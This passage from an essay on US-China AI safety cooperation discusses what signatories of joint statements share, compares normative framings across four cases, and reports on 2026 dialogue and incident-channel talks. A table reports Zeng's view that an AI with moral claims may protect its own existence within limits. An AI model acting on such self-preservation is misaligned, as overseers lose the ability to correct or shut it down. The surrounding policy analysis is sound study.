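Because of political pressure, we can't tell whether the Chinese signatories would apply their principles to their own state's use of AI. The sceptic is right that we can learn almost nothing about this from a signature.

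### Does anyone favour extinction?

If the signatories share a principle, it is most plausibly that preventing human extinction and loss of control matters more than faster progress. This would explain why they ask for measures that take time and money, such as a large share of research budgets and, for Yao and Bengio, a conditional ban on superintelligence.

The obvious objection is that everyone opposes extinction. A belief that nearly all human beings hold can't mark out a community of experts.

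Not quite everyone opposes human extinction. In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who later won the Turing Award, argued that people should prepare for AI to succeed them instead of resisting it. But such views are rare, and the better reply is that opposing extinction requires no sacrifice, while many people reject the sacrifices needed to prevent it. The American investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He doesn't want humanity to die out, but he puts faster AI development ahead of caution.

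A little arithmetic shows how much room there is between people who all oppose extinction. Say that someone values humanity's survival as much as *V* years of AI progress, and believes that a pause would cut the chance of extinction by *p*. If nothing else matters to her, she should accept a pause of up to *p* × *V* years. With invented numbers:

| | Survival is worth 100 years of progress | Survival is worth 10,000 years of progress |
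|---|---|---|
| The pause cuts the risk by 1 percentage point | 1 year | 100 years |
| The pause cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points | About 4 days | 1 year |

The person who would accept a pause of only four days and the one who would accept a century both oppose extinction. The two who would accept one year have opposite reasons. One is very afraid of AI but doesn't give survival much priority, while the other thinks the danger is small but gives survival enormous priority. Only the second has a strong principle, but both could sign a call for a one-year pause, and their signatures wouldn't show the difference. A pollster could distinguish them by fixing the probability in the question: "If a pause cut the risk by one percentage point, how long a pause would you accept?"

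Gao said that restrictions should target systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, which is close to a red line. On the same panel, Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, called AI an engineered system, not an uncontrollable force of nature. He compared it to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't stopped innovation, and wanted companies to be required to report incidents. Gao and Gong may rank survival as highly as Yao does but think the danger is smaller or easier to manage. In Haas's terms, that would be a difference in causal beliefs. So we can't conclude from "development is paramount" that they reject the principle, just as we can't conclude from a signature that the signer holds it strongly.

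Survival can "outrank" progress without having absolute priority over it. Someone who gave survival absolute priority would have to reject every technology that raised the risk even slightly, and the signatories also want the benefits of AI.

### How much Haas's criterion requires

Hardly any group of experts would meet Haas's requirement of shared principled beliefs if it meant a full ethics, covering what people owe to each other, to the state and to other living things. Haas's whale scientists didn't need a common view of property or religion, and Adler's arms controllers belonged to several factions. Even considered alone, Western AI scientists would fail, because they disagree among themselves about why safety matters.

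It is more reasonable to require one value that guides action in the experts' own field. That value has to forbid something they might otherwise want, such as releasing a profitable model early, and supply the part of the argument that the forecast can't. Putting survival and control ahead of speed meets both conditions.

A shared principled belief isn't enough to make people an epistemic community. Any two people who dislike fires would share one by this standard, which critics may find too easy, but they would also have to agree on what causes fires, what counts as evidence and a programme for preventing them. The signatories agree on the causes of AI risk, at least on paper, and red lines give them a programme. Their shared standards of evidence are weaker, because they have a common training in computer science but no accepted method yet for proving that an advanced AI is safe.

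On this reading, the series' regular signatories, such as Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Bengio and Russell, probably form an epistemic community on loss of control. It is harder to say the same of everyone on the lists, because some people signed only once and Fu Ying's expertise is in diplomacy.

Scientists who share only one value can't answer as a group when that value doesn't settle the question. If a government asks whether an AI might escape human control, scientists in Beijing and Montreal should give much the same answer. But if it asks what it may do to its citizens with an AI that obeys, each scientist will give a personal answer or none at all.

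### Four cases

Four cases show how much each normative framing (the values people give as their reason for AI safety) implies beyond the shared principle. In the last column, "weights" are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. Verdicts marked "inferred" follow from the framing's reasoning, but nobody cited here has given them for that case. The other verdicts come from the person or body named.

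| Framing | An AI that obeys an authoritarian government | A pause that freezes a poorer country's disadvantage | An AI with moral claims of its own | Publishing the weights of a powerful model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and controllable | Acceptable (inferred) | Acceptable if it binds rivals equally (inferred) | Control comes first (inferred) | Risky, as nobody can repair every copy (TC260) |
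| State responsibility | An internal affair (inferred) | Wrong, as countries have an equal right to develop AI (inferred) | Each state decides (inferred) | Each state decides under its own law (inferred) |
| People-centred | Depends on whether people benefit (inferred) | Unjust without help to catch up (inferred) | AI serves people and has no claims on them (inferred) | Good if it makes access cheap (inferred) |
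| Harmony | Bad if it enforces sameness (inferred) | Better to slow down, but share what exists (inferred) | It may protect its own existence, within limits (Zeng) | No clear verdict (inferred) |
| Humanist | No threat to survival, but a threat to agency (inferred) | Acceptable if the risk is high enough (inferred) | Human survival comes first (inferred) | Wrong if the model could cause a catastrophe (inferred) |
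| Liberal | A danger in itself (Bengio) | Needs the consent of those it holds back (inferred) | Depends on whether the AI counts as a person (inferred) | Spreads both power and danger (inferred) |

Most of the cells are inferences, because scientists rarely publish verdicts on cases like these.

The official Chinese framings and the liberal one differ most sharply over the obedient AI, as they did over the censored chatbot. But the division isn't simply between China and the West. Someone who takes harmony as seriously as Chenyang Li does should object to an AI that silences every critic, while a Western engineer who only wants machines to obey has no grounds to object. The shared principle doesn't help here, because humans are still in control of the AI and it doesn't threaten them with extinction.

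The disagreement over a pause is easier to settle than it looks, because a treaty could stop work on the few most powerful models and share the existing ones. That would satisfy the humanist and largely satisfy someone who defends development. The liberal question of who agreed to the pause would remain.

Zeng differs from both Washington and Beijing on how to treat an AI with moral claims. But his principles make an exception for extreme existential risks, so he accepts the shared principle in emergencies and disagrees with it in ordinary circumstances.

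People who share a framing can still disagree about publishing model weights. An official who worries about dangerous software will want to restrict them, while a colleague who worries about American export bans will value a model that no foreign company can switch off. A liberal may welcome published weights because they break up a monopoly, yet fear what a terrorist could do with them. The shared principle supports withholding the weights of the most dangerous models, because nobody can recall weights once they are public. The London signatories propose a compromise that filters the training data but leaves the weights open.

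### "Superintelligence", "AI" and the November talks

The American and Chinese governments have meanwhile been negotiating without agreeing on what to call the technology, though both still called it AI in May 2026. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* quotes US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying the "two AI superpowers are going to start talking".

By the time Xi visited Washington in September, the Trump administration preferred the term "super intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House announced the two leaders had agreed to use it. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Trump wrote that Xi "seemed to like" the term, and that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording". The following Monday, a ministry spokesman promised further exchanges through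 the "artificial intelligence intergovernmental dialogue". Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* notes that Washington calls the same talks the US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue.

The talks could go ahead because both delegations understood what they were discussing, but a rule would need an agreed definition. AI safety researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a machine far more capable than people, while the White House uses it for AI as a whole. A ban on superintelligence would stop a few projects under the researchers' definition but every chatbot under the White House's.

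The two governments also need to agree on which events to report to each other. Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has called for a common vocabulary of risk. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, argues that coordination is impossible if the two sides don't define "major risk" in the same way. Gong Ke likewise wants them to align their definitions of an AI accident.

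The American specialists quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* show how widely definitions of a reportable incident could differ. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology, thinks an AI agent that gains unauthorised access to websites in either country would probably trigger a report. Kyle Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as a cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent broke into a Chinese company's servers but did no damage, Washington would have to report it under the first standard but not the second.

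In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), Chan proposes, much in Sunstein's spirit, that the governments begin by sharing limited information about particular incidents, including ones already in the news, and build up from there. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it too early to treat AI as a matter of arms control, partly because the two countries perceive the risks differently.

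Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Chinese and US officials held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks in the United States. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and keep "human judgment firmly in command", according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

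Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi asks both countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Bessent said afterwards that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments have yet to decide which operations it covers and how much a human has to do. This is a clear example of an incompletely specified agreement, because even an officer who has ten seconds to approve a machine's list of targets counts as "involved".

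It is less clear whether the dialogue's November session took place. *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), in Taiwan's United Daily News, reported that both sides had confirmed it for 27 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of it. The Free Press Journal, relaying the South China Morning Post, wrote the following month that the status of both the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear, and that Bessent and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on AI in Shenzhen.
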